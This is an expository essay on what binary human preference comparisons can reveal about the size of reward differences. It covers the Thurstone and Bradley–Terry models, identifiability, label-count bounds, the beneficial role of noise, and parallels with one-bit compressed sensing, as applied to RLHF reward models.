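# How much binary human comparisons can reveal about a complex reward function

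## What a comparison records

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two things is better. By the 1920s psychologists were using such judgments to build scales for things that no instrument measures, such as the quality of handwriting. Food companies and chess federations later adopted the method, and AI developers now use it to train language models. The method is appealing partly because the question is easy. Tsukida and Gupta (2011) point out in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that a mark of 3 out of 10 may mean different things to different people, who don't need to agree about marks to say whether A is better than B.

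In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. If a reader picks the one in rhyming couplets, the dataset records the request, the two poems and which one she chose. It does not record how much better she found it, why, whether she hesitated, or whether she would pick the same poem tomorrow. Some interfaces collect more detail. The one used for Anthropic's early Claude models offered eight grades, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

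The person who compares two answers is a rater, and the recorded choice is a label. Developers want to use many labels to infer a reward function, a rule that gives every answer a number for how good it is. The difference between two answers' numbers is their reward gap.

Suppose everyone agrees that answer C is better than B and B is better than A. Reward functions that give A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10, both fit that order. A rater who never erred would give the same labels under both, although B is nearly as bad as A in the first case and nearly as good as C in the second. Information about which of two answers is better is called ordinal, while information about how much better it is, at least relative to other gaps, is called cardinal. In this example, the cardinal information is whether the step from A to B is a ninth of the step from B to C or nine times as large.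 Tsukida and Gupta compare a cardinal scale to temperature. Fahrenheit and Celsius have different zeros and different degrees, but if the temperature rose twice as much this morning as yesterday morning, that is true on both scales.

### Thurstone's model

An observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always give the same answer. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) explains this by assuming that each time someone looks at a specimen, it strikes them as somewhat better or worse than it usually does. These impressions follow a normal distribution around a typical value, which is the specimen's place on the scale. In each comparison, the observer picks the specimen that strikes them as better at that moment.

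The difference between two normally distributed impressions is itself normally distributed, so the probability of each answer follows directly. Write r₁ and r₂ for the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ for the spreads of the impressions, and ρ for the correlation between them. Then

P(1 beats 2) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / σ₁₂ ), where σ₁₂ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The quantity σ₁₂ is the noise scale, the typical size of the random error in the judgment. Run backwards, the formula turns a frequency into a distance. If the observer prefers specimen 1 on 84% of occasions, the two specimens lie one σ₁₂ apart.

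This general form has too many unknowns, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The most widely used is Case V, which assumes that all specimens have the same spread and that the impressions are uncorrelated. He recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling".

For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing makes impressions normally distributed, rather than assuming that they are. This definition can fail, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one specimen normal must do the same for all the others. He thought that verifying this would be a fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. For a group of people who each judge once, normality is an assumption, and he thought it safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way".

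### The Bradley–Terry model

The other standard model came out of food tasting. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to sensory tests, where people tire quickly and judge better with few samples in front of them. One of the original examples had two judges comparing roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each item i gets a positive "worth" πᵢ, and the chance of choosing an item is its share of the pair's total worth:

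P(1 beats 2) = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/s))

The right-hand form, used for language models, comes from setting r = s·ln π, where s is the noise scale. Bradley and Terry had already advised readers of their paper to base any statement about differences between items on the logarithms of the worths (the passage is reprinted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*).

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published the same formula in 1928 to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs play each other more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, suggests that the prominent researchers of the 1950s may not have known of it, since they did not cite it. The earliest citation he could find in the field is from 1955. He also traces the Elo ratings used in chess today to the same model.

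In the Bradley–Terry model, the cardinal information comes from the odds of a choice, which are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice. These odds multiply along a chain, so if raters prefer C to B by three to one and B to A by two to one, they must prefer C to A by six to one. The log odds therefore add, like distances along a line, and they equal the reward gap when s is 1. Three items give three win rates but only two independent gaps, so under the model the third win rate can contradict the other two. Bradley wrote that in his experience with food and consumer tests the model usually fitted well, and that where it failed, one item often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

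The two models are more closely related than their formulas suggest. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes how Thurstone's model of two noisy impressions also yields Bradley–Terry if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one. Thompson and Singh (1967) gave a psychological interpretation in which an impression is normally distributed if it is the average of many small stimuli, and typically Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. In practice, nobody appears to choose between the models on these grounds.

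### How far the two curves agree

Both models use an S-shaped curve, called the link function, to turn the reward gap into a probability. Thurstone uses the cumulative normal curve and Bradley–Terry the logistic curve, and the two must be put in the same units before they can be compared. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a conversion factor of about 1.8 for matching the variances of the curves, and 1.7 by another argument. *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* (Camilli, 1994) gives 1.702 as the factor that minimizes the largest vertical distance between them. After a suitable adjustment, the curves never differ by more than about 0.01, a figure also given in *Extraction of informative statistical features in the problem of forecasting time series* (2026). Most experiments cannot detect a difference of one percentage point, and Hamilton and colleagues and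 Bradley both report that the fitted models are very similar.

But curves that give similar win rates for the same gap can assign very different gaps to the same win rate. This happens near 0 and 1, where both curves are nearly flat and the logistic curve approaches its limit much more slowly. The table gives the gap that each formula assigns to a win rate, in units of Thurstone's noise scale, with 1.702 as the conversion factor.

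| Share of raters choosing the better item | Gap under Thurstone | Gap under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.70 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 4.06 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 5.41 |

The choice between the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models hardly matters when people prefer one item up to 90% of the time. At 99.9%, the Bradley–Terry gap is almost a third larger. Changing units can't remove this difference, because a 99.9% gap is 4.6 times a 75% gap under Thurstone and 6.3 times under Bradley–Terry. The good agreement between the models in the literature therefore applies to items that people often confuse. When one item almost always wins, the size of the gap depends largely on which curve the analyst picked.

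### What the labels leave undetermined

Add 100 to every reward and nothing happens. Both formulas contain only r₁ − r₂, the constant cancels, and every probability stays as it was. Statisticians describe this with the word identifiable. In the definition of Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, a model is identifiable if two different sets of rewards never produce the same probabilities for the comparisons made. More loosely, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would pin it down. By this standard the rewards themselves are not identifiable and the gaps between them are, once the noise scale is fixed. The usual remedy is a convention, such as making all rewards sum to zero. (Zermelo's version of the problem was that he could multiply all his chess strengths by the same number, which is the same ambiguity before taking logarithms.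 He fixed the total at 100.)

The convention determines the rewards only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. This condition is hard to meet for language models because raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Without links between prompts, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every comparison probability unchanged. A reward model may still give 3 to a poem and 5 to a proof, but the labels did not determine that difference, so it is not evidence that the proof is better.

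Comparisons also leave the units of reward undetermined, because reward and noise scale enter both formulas only as a ratio. A gap of 2 with a noise scale of 1 produces the same labels as a gap of 20 with a noise scale of 10, so the labels can't distinguish strong preferences judged carelessly from weak preferences judged carefully. Analysts normally set the noise scale to 1, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes as absorbing it into the utilities. A reward gap of 1.1 then represents only three-to-one odds of choosing the higher-reward option.

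This does little harm if the noise scale is the same for all pairs, because the scale cancels when one gap is divided by another. If the scale varies, the ratios are wrong too. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) gives a worked example with three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. The spread of judgments is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B is placed one of A's standard deviations above A, and C is placed one of B's standard deviations above B, so the upper gap is 1.5 times the lower one. Yet the formula gives 71% for both B over A and C over B, so an analyst who assumed equal noise would report two equal gaps.

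### From labels to a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize reward. Someone normally has to write the reward function by hand, which is hard for a household robot and harder for a helpful conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead learn the reward function from people's judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011.

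Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Then they have it produce several answers to the same prompt and collect labels on pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It scores both answers in each labelled pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability for the rater's label. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels more probable, and the penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

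In the last stage, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The size of the gap between two answers' scores matters here, because a large gap can justify a move that a small one would not. But the training procedure has no information about whether the rater thought the difference was large.

### Three separate questions

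The question of whether comparisons reveal "how much better" one answer is than another often combines three questions with different answers. The first is identifiability, meaning what unlimited labels would determine, and it depends on the model of the noise. The second is how many labels a given precision takes. A gap in reward can be identifiable in principle and still need more labels than anyone will pay for. The third is how the result will be used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model has to get only the order right, because it is used to pick out good answers, and any function that rises whenever the true reward rises will do that. This is correct for choosing the best of ten drafts, but not for uses in which someone weighs a gap against another quantity, such as a risk or the penalty for drift.

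To estimate how many labels are needed, we can measure information in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand, as with the toss of a fair coin. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a toss gives only about 0.47 bits on average, because the result is easier to guess. (The formula is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), where p is the chance of heads.) A label has two possible values, so it gives at most one bit on average. Singling out one of a thousand equally likely values for a reward gap takes about ten bits, and therefore at least ten labels even under ideal conditions.

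A comparison rarely provides a full bit of information about the reward function, because a label can be unpredictable without being informative. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time, and someone picks one at random and tosses it. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the result has one bit of uncertainty, but seeing it provides only 0.19 bits of information about which coin was tossed. The other 0.81 bits come from the randomness of the toss.

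Fisher information measures how precisely one observation can locate an unknown number. If a coin lands heads with probability p, one toss carries Fisher information 1/(p(1−p)) about p. After n tosses, the typical error in estimating p is about √(p(1−p)/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses of a fair coin. The information one toss carries about the coin's log odds is instead p(1−p), which is largest for a fair coin and shrinks as the coin becomes lopsided. After 100 tosses, the typical error in the log odds is 0.2 for a fair coin and about 1 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, even though p itself is known much more precisely for the lopsided coin. The reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model is the log odds, so comparisons measure it less precisely when one option nearly always wins. Thurstone noticed the same problem in his own model. He warned that observed shares of 0.99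 and 0.55 are not equally reliable, and gave a formula for weighting them.

Random error reduces the information in each label, but both models rely on it to estimate the gaps in reward, because a perfectly consistent rater would reveal only the order. Engineers who can record only the sign of a signal sometimes add noise of known distribution first, called dither, because the share of positive signs then depends on the signal's size. A rater's inconsistency also enters before the judgment is reduced to one bit, but nobody designed it and its distribution is a guess, so it is an open question how closely it resembles dither.

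## One pair judged many times

Suppose a rater compares the same two essays n times, independently each time, and the better essay's reward exceeds the other's by a fixed gap Δ. Independence is a strong assumption, because a rater who remembers an earlier answer will tend to repeat it, and a hundred copies of one answer provide no more information than a single label. But if labels can't reveal the size of the gap under these favorable conditions, they are unlikely to do so under worse ones.

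A rater who makes no errors picks the better essay every time, whether the reward gap between the two essays is 1 or 1,000. Every positive gap produces the same labels, so repeating the comparison adds no information after the first label.

Now let her err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with noise scale s, and write x = Δ/s for the gap in noise units. The better essay wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

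which is 73% for a gap of one noise unit and 95% for a gap of three. An analyst who sees k wins in n comparisons can run the formula backwards and estimate x as ln(k/(n−k)). For 950 wins in 1,000 this gives 2.9. The rater still reports only which essay is better, but the rate at which she gets it wrong depends on how far apart the essays are, and that is how noise turns a sign into a magnitude.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set one bar up to three steps closer than the other, so the true gap was known. The pooled choices follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14 per step, on which the closer bar wins about 76%, 91% and 97% of the time at gaps of one, two and three steps. A single choice, however, carried 0.33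 bits of information about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

The second figure is almost zero because, if either bar is equally likely to be the closer one, a single label has an even chance of favoring either bar, whatever the size of the gap. Judging the same pair twice gives the first evidence of size, because the two labels agree 61% of the time at a gap of one noise unit and 91% of the time at a gap of three.

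Repeated labels on one pair reveal only x, the gap Δ relative to the noise scale s. Xing shows that when both Δ and s are unknown, the Fisher information about the two has rank one, so more labels on the same pair sharpen the estimate of their ratio but don't determine either number separately. The ratio provides cardinal information only when it can be compared with that of a second gap judged with the same noise.

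### Where the curve comes from

The step from 95% to 3 noise units used the logistic curve, and nothing in the labels on one pair supports that choice. Assuming only that the errors average zero is not enough, because a rater can meet that condition and still usually pick the worse essay. If the gap is 1 and her error is −2 nine times in ten and +18 the tenth time, her average error is zero, but she picks the worse essay 90% of the time. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), which studies whether people use the same preferences when they choose as when they name a value, makes the general point that if noise need only have mean zero, a person with one stable preference can produce any pattern of choices and valuations.

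A better assumption is that an error is as likely to favour one item as the other. With enough labels, the majority then picks the better item, so the sign of the reward difference is identifiable. Its size still can't be identified, because the meaning of "one noise unit" depends on the shape of the error distribution. *Time will tell* (2018) calls it well known but rarely stated that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about how the noise is distributed.

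If there are many items, those assumptions don't have to specify a particular curve, such as the normal or logistic. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the argument in 1958 in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. It requires only that win rates behave as if they depended on the gap alone, through some rising curve that can stay unknown.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out the idea. Write P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b. They look for a scale u such that

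P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

so that equal win rates mean equal gaps. Debreu's main condition is that whenever P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), also P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). This looks odd until one writes it in gaps. If a − b is at least c − d, then adding b − c to both sides makes a − c at least b − d, so any scale of the required kind forces the condition to hold. He adds two conditions of richness. Whenever a win rate against some item lies between two observed ones, some item must have exactly that win rate, and P(a, c) must vary continuously with P(a, b) and P(b, c). Under these conditions a scale exists, and any two such scales differ only in their zero and their unit, like Fahrenheit and Celsius.

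Given a good essay A and a bad essay B, an analyst can look for an essay C such that A beats C exactly as often as C beats B. C is then halfway between A and B on the reward scale. Repeating this between A and C, and between C and B, marks the quarters, then the eighths, and so on. The analyst can then plot win rate against distance on this scale to find the link function without having assumed one.

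A noiseless judge reveals much less, even over many items. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, works out what an order alone implies about gaps. A gap is at least as large as any gap nested inside it, so if A is above B and B above C, the step from A to C is at least as large as the step from A to B. But the order never ranks two consecutive steps, such as A to B and B to C. With four items split into two pairs, the pairs' gaps are incomparable in a third of all possible orders, and choice frequencies can settle those cases.

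Win rates can fix the distances between items only if there are plenty of items. Suppose there are only three, and A beats C most often, A beats B less often, and B beats C least often but still more than half the time. Then B can sit anywhere between C and the midpoint between A and C. Davidson and Marschak also prove that for three items a scale exists as long as the win rates satisfy strong transitivity, which here requires only that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. Three items therefore barely test the theory that a scale exists.

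This inference assumes that the noise depends only on the gap. In Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 gambling experiments, cited in *Time will tell*, people chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often as the estimated difference grew. This fits the assumption, but the experimenters had also estimated the utilities from choices, so the tilted bars are cleaner evidence. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) describes a 1998 test by Loomes and Sugden that combined the assumption with expected utility, the theory that people value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Their data firmly rejected the combination, but researchers still dispute whether the assumption or expected utility is at fault.

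Equal win rates also fail to show equal gaps when one option always wins, and no one disputes this. People always take six cents over five, and they always take a large sum over nothing. If equal win rates meant equal gaps, one cent would be worth as much as the large sum, which Davidson and Marschak call intuitively absurd. An old rule in psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, already made an exception for such cases. It held that differences people notice equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, adds that six cents transparently dominates five, and that people choose a transparently dominant option every time, however small the difference. (In Bradley–Terry terms, the noise for that pair is tiny.) So a win rate of 100% is not even good evidence that the gap is large.

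### The price of a large gap

Under Bradley–Terry, the higher-reward option doesn't win every time, because the logistic curve never reaches 1. In principle, each reward gap therefore has its own win rate, though measuring it may take many judgments.

As with the lopsided coin, the log odds are harder to pin down than p itself. They change by 1/(p(1−p)) for each unit of change in p. Squaring this factor and multiplying it by the variance of the observed share gives

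variance of the estimated gap ≈ [1/(p(1−p))]² × p(1−p)/n = 1/(n p(1−p))

in squared noise units. For a standard error of 0.1 the analyst therefore needs about 100/(p(1−p)) labels.

| Gap in noise units | Share choosing the better item | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 | Expected labels for the worse item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 510 | 137 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2,200 | 105 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 40,500 | 100 |
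| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million | 100 |

The last column explains the one before it. Unless the gap is small, the standard error is about one over the square root of the number of upsets, meaning labels that favor the worse item. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about a hundred upsets, however many labels that takes. When the gap is ten noise units, an upset occurs about once every 22,000 labels, and the other labels mostly show how rare upsets are.

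With an affordable number of labels the estimate simply breaks. At a gap of ten noise units, 1,000 labels are unanimous 96% of the time, k equals n, and the formula returns infinity. Those 1,000 labels do support a lower limit: with 95% confidence the gap exceeds 5.8 noise units. A gap of 7 and a gap of 700 would both fit them comfortably. This is saturation, and from the analyst's side it looks just like the noiseless judge. (If other items lie between the two, comparing neighbours along the way is far cheaper.)

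These figures also depend on the thickness of the logistic tail. Under Thurstone's normal errors, with the usual conversion factor of 1.702, the gap in the last row would produce an upset about once in 470 million labels. So the number of labels needed to measure a large gap, like the gap's estimated size, depends on a part of the curve that almost no dataset covers.

### The best amount of noise

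If too little noise hides the gap, some noise must be better than none, and one can ask how much. Fix the gap at 10 units of reward. Suppose someone can set the noise scale s to any value and knows what it is. Xing gives the Fisher information of one label about Δ in this case as p(1−p)/s², so after n labels the standard error is s/√(n p(1−p)). Dividing by Δ, which equals s·x, gives the relative error:

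relative error = 1 / (x √(n p(1−p)))

The best noise level is the one that maximizes x²p(1−p). For the logistic curve p(1−p) = 1/(4 cosh²(x/2)), so the logarithm of that expression is 2 ln x − 2 ln cosh(x/2) plus a constant. Its derivative is 2/x − tanh(x/2), which is zero when

x tanh(x/2) = 2.

The solution is x ≈ 2.40, so the noise scale should be the gap divided by 2.4, or about 4.2 here. The better item then wins about 92% of the time.

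The product x²p(1−p) is small when the noise is very low or very high. As the noise falls, x grows because the same gap covers more noise units, but upsets become rare and p(1−p) falls roughly like e⁻ˣ, which eventually outweighs the growth in x². As the noise rises, upsets become common, but their frequency depends little on the size of the gap. The win rate near a tie is about ½ + x/4, so with a noise scale of 100 the gap shifts the win rate only from 50% to 52.5%. Measuring the gap to within 1% then means measuring that shift to within 0.025 percentage points.

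| Noise scale (gap of 10) | Share choosing the better item | Labels to measure the gap within 1% | Labels for a 99% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 4.0 million | 2,160 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 51,000 | 23 |
| 4.2 | 92% | 23,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 60,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 2.2 million | 1 |
| 0.5 | 99.9999998% | 12 billion | 1 |

"Within 1%" means a standard error of 1% of the gap. Any win rate between about 75% and 99% requires at most twice as many labels as the optimal win rate.

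The best noise setting depends on the gap, which the analyst is trying to estimate, but she can tell from the win rate which way her setting is off. A win rate of 60% means there is too much noise for this pair, and 99.9% means there is too little. The optimum also holds when s is unknown, provided she wants the ratio of two gaps judged with the same s, because only the relative errors in x then remain.

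Normal noise gives almost the same answer. In *Multiple Parameter Estimation With Quantized Channel Output*, Mezghani, Antreich and Nossek (2010) studied a radio receiver that keeps only the sign of each noisy sample and has to estimate the strength of the channel. This is mathematically the same as Thurstone's problem for one pair, and their estimator inverts his formula. They find that the relative error is smallest when the squared ratio of signal to noise is 2.4807. This corresponds to a gap of 1.575 standard deviations, at which the better item wins 94% of the time. Measuring that gap to within 1% takes about 16,400 labels, somewhat fewer than the logistic curve requires at the gap where its relative error is smallest.

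Noise helps only because the receiver keeps nothing but the sign of each reading. If it recorded the full readings, less noise would always be better. Mezghani and colleagues show that when the noise is heavy, the signs still retain 2/π, or 64%, of the Fisher information in the full readings. For two nearly equal essays, the analyst would therefore need only about a third fewer labels if the rater could report her exact momentary impression.

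### The sign is another matter

The last column of the table gives the number of labels after which a majority vote picks the better item with at least 99% probability. This number never rises as the noise falls, so there is no intermediate optimum. A rater with little noise shows which item is better in one label, but would need billions to show how much better it is. Inconsistency in human judgment is therefore useful for learning the size of the difference, but only hinders learning which item is better.

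The cost has a floor that no cleverer method can get under. Consider two hypotheses, that the first item is better by x noise units and that the second is better by x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well data separate two hypotheses, is for one label

(2p − 1) ln(p/(1−p)) = x tanh(x/2).

This expression equals 2 at the best noise level for size, which may be a coincidence. Here it keeps increasing with x, like x²/2 for small gaps and like x for large ones, so more noise always lowers it.

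Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, prove a result whose simplest case is one pair judged n times. Whatever rule the analyst uses, under at least one of the two hypotheses she errs with probability at least ¼ exp(−n x tanh(x/2)). To keep the chance of error below δ she therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (x tanh(x/2)).

For 99% reliability, the bound is 7 labels at a gap of one noise unit and about 640 at a tenth of a unit. A majority vote takes 23 and 2,160, so the bound is too low by a factor of about three, but it scales correctly near a tie, where halving the gap quadruples the number of labels. Xing derives a similar bound with 2(1−2δ)² in place of the logarithm. It is weaker when the analyst wants near certainty, because it levels off as δ shrinks while the true requirement keeps growing.

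Both bounds let the analyst know x beforehand, which is generous. If she doesn't know it, she also doesn't know when to stop. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, show that the requirement then grows in proportion to

(p − ½)⁻² × [ log log (1/|p − ½|) + log(1/δ) ].

The first term in the bracket accounts for not knowing the win rate in advance. It stays small because it is a double logarithm. Even at a win rate of 50.1% it is about 1.9, against 4.6 for the second term at 99% reliability. The factor in front of the bracket raises the number of comparisons much more.

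### Noise that helps a detector

Engineers and physicists knew that noise could be useful well before anyone applied the idea to preferences. They call the effect stochastic resonance. According to *Statistical analysis of stochastic resonance with ergodic diffusion noise*, the term dates from work in the early 1980s on the periodic advance of glaciers. It now covers any system that transmits a signal better with added noise. One accepted way to find the best noise level is to maximize the Fisher information, as in the calculation above.

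In one-bit sensors, a moderate amount of noise improves the measurement. *Signal Recovery From 1-Bit Quantized Noisy Samples via Adaptive Thresholding* (2018) computes the mutual information between an unknown quantity and a one-bit sample of it, and finds that this information does not fall steadily as the noise power rises. Mezghani and colleagues see the same effect with 200 samples, where their estimate gets worse as the signal-to-noise ratio rises past a certain point.

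Stochastic resonance is a reason to add noise only when there is too little of it. *Polarization Discrimination Imaging of objects hidden in turbid media* (2019) deals with the opposite case, a flickering light seen through a cloudy medium, with an amplitude at most a tenth of the noise. The noise is already above the best level and the experimenters can't remove it, so they move the detector's thresholds to 1.064 standard deviations on either side of zero. The noise is also too high when a rater compares two essays that win 52% and 48% of the time, and if she became less consistent, the gap between them would only be harder to measure. For a pair that she has judged the same way a thousand times in a row, adding chosen and calibrated noise would be the only way to estimate the gap from her labels.

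## Recovering a signal from its signs

Engineers have proved a good deal about what can be recovered with calibrated noise. Their standard problem is one-bit compressed sensing, in which a device measures an unknown list of numbers x, such as the strengths of the frequencies in a radio signal, along many known directions. For each direction a, the device computes the projection of x on a, written a·x, by multiplying the entries of x by the matching entries of a and adding up the products. It outputs only the sign of the total, positive or negative. The engineer has to reconstruct x from the directions and the signs.

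Engineers keep only the sign of each measurement because a signal converter's power use, price and chip area can grow exponentially with its resolution, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization*. A circuit that outputs only a sign is cheap and fast, so many crude measurements may work better than a few precise ones. Comparison labels have the same form if the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Each label is then the sign of the projection of the weights, x, onto the difference between the two answers' features.

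### Direction without size

The signs of x's projections can reveal at most which way x points, not its length (also called its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Suppose x = (2, −1) and the directions are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 2). The projections are 1, −1 and −4, so the signs are plus, minus, minus. For 10x the projections are 10, −10 and −40, and the signs are the same. More directions won't help, because multiplying x by a positive number multiplies every projection by that number, which leaves the signs unchanged.

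The signs can reveal the direction of x very precisely. Each sign shows on which side of a plane through the origin x lies. In two dimensions, 100 random lines through the origin cut the circle of possible directions into 200 arcs averaging 1.8 degrees, and the signs identify the arc that contains the direction of x. In higher dimensions, engineers usually assume that x is sparse, with at most k nonzero entries. For this case, *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan, 2026) summarizes results showing that the worst-case error in the direction after m signs is at least about k/m for any method and any set of measurements. It also reports that an efficient algorithm achieves this error, apart from logarithmic factors, when the entries of the measurement directions come from a normal distribution.

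None of this requires noise, whereas a rater who judged a single pair without error revealed only which item ranked higher. Signs reveal more here because the varied directions weigh the entries of x against one another. In the example, enough signs would show that the first entry is −2 times the second, but not whether the entries are 2 and −1 or 20 and −10.

### Adding dither

Now let the device add a random number τ to a projection v before taking the sign, with τ equally likely to fall anywhere between −L and L. If v also lies in that range, then

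P(v + τ > 0) = P(τ > −v) = (L + v) / (2L).

Count a positive sign as +1 and a negative sign as −1. The average sign is the probability of a plus minus the probability of a minus:

(L + v)/(2L) − (L − v)/(2L) = v/L.

Multiplying the average sign by L therefore gives v. Suppose L is 10 and v is 3. The sign is positive 65% of the time, so 1,000 measurements give about 650 pluses and 350 minuses. Their average is about 0.3, and ten times that is about 3. The standard error of this estimate of v is √((L² − v²)/m), or about 0.3 here.

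If v is 12, the sum v + τ lies between 2 and 22, and every sign is positive. The signs average 1, so the estimate is 10. A value of 1,000 gives the same signs and the same estimate.

A very large L avoids this failure but reduces precision. With L at 100, the standard error for v = 3 after 1,000 signs is 3.2, larger than the value itself. An engineer measuring many projections has to set L by the largest, so the small ones need more signs to reach the same relative precision. At L = 10, a value of 0.3 needs about 110 times as many signs as a value of 3.

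Uniform dither has a further advantage over normal or logistic noise in that it can handle a v that fluctuates from one measurement to the next. Because the average sign is proportional to v, L times the average sign then gives the average of v. This requires only that v stays within the range and that the dither is independent of it. Chen, Wang and colleagues build their estimators on this result.

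The rater described earlier has an error of −2 nine times in ten and +18 the tenth time, so when the true gap is 1, her momentary impression of it is −1 or 19. Suppose someone could add uniform dither with L = 20 to that impression before she chose. The better essay would win 47.5% of the time when her impression is −1 and 97.5% when it is 19, or 52.5% overall. The average sign is then 0.05, and multiplying it by 20 recovers the true gap of 1. The analyst would need about 40,000 labels for a standard error of 0.1, but all she would need to know about the rater's errors is their range and that their mean is zero. Thurstone's formula can't do this because the normal curve is nonlinear, and the average of a nonlinear function depends on the whole distribution of errors.

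Some signals occasionally take values that no reasonable L can cover. Chen, Wang and colleagues have the device cap these values before it adds the dither. A low cap biases the estimate, while a high one requires a larger L and so more measurements. For a sparse x, the estimate's error falls like 1/√m when large values are very rare, and like 1/m^(1/3) when they are common enough that only the fourth moments are bounded.

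### Recovering the length

*One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (Knudson, Saab and Ward, 2016) gives two ways to recover the length of x as well as its direction. In one, the device adds a different known shift b, drawn from a normal distribution, to each projection. The sign of a·x + b is also the sign of the projection of a longer vector, (x, 1), onto (a, b), so an algorithm that recovers only directions can find the direction of (x, 1). If it returns (0.6, −0.3, 0.3), the engineer divides everything by 0.3 to make the last entry 1 and gets x = (2, −1).

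This requires normally distributed measurement directions and a known upper limit on the length. With m signs, the guaranteed error shrinks only like 1/m^(1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many signs. In simulations, the actual error shrank like 1/m.

Their other method uses one fixed threshold t for all measurements. The projections of x onto random normal vectors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the length of x, so the share of projections below t is Φ(t/length). If 69% fall below a threshold of 1, the length is 2. The engineer needs both a lower and an upper limit on the length. With limits of 1 and 2, the theorem requires about 548,000 signs to estimate the length to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For a vector of length 2, the usual large-sample approximation gives about 10,600, so the theorem's requirement is very conservative.

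The threshold in this method is deterministic. It fixes the length of x because it is a known quantity in the same units as x, and known random shifts work for the same reason. A rater's labels come with no such quantity.

### Measurements that are not Gaussian

Normally distributed directions simplify proofs but are rare in hardware. *Tuning-free one-bit covariance estimation using data-driven dithering* (2023) notes that with all thresholds at zero, positive results cover only Gaussian and closely related measurements. *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (Dirksen and Mendelson, 2018) shows how easily other measurements can fail. Suppose every entry of a direction is +1 or −1. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, −½) point 27 degrees apart, but the sign of either vector's projection onto such a direction always matches the sign of the direction's first entry,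 so no number of these measurements can tell the two vectors apart.

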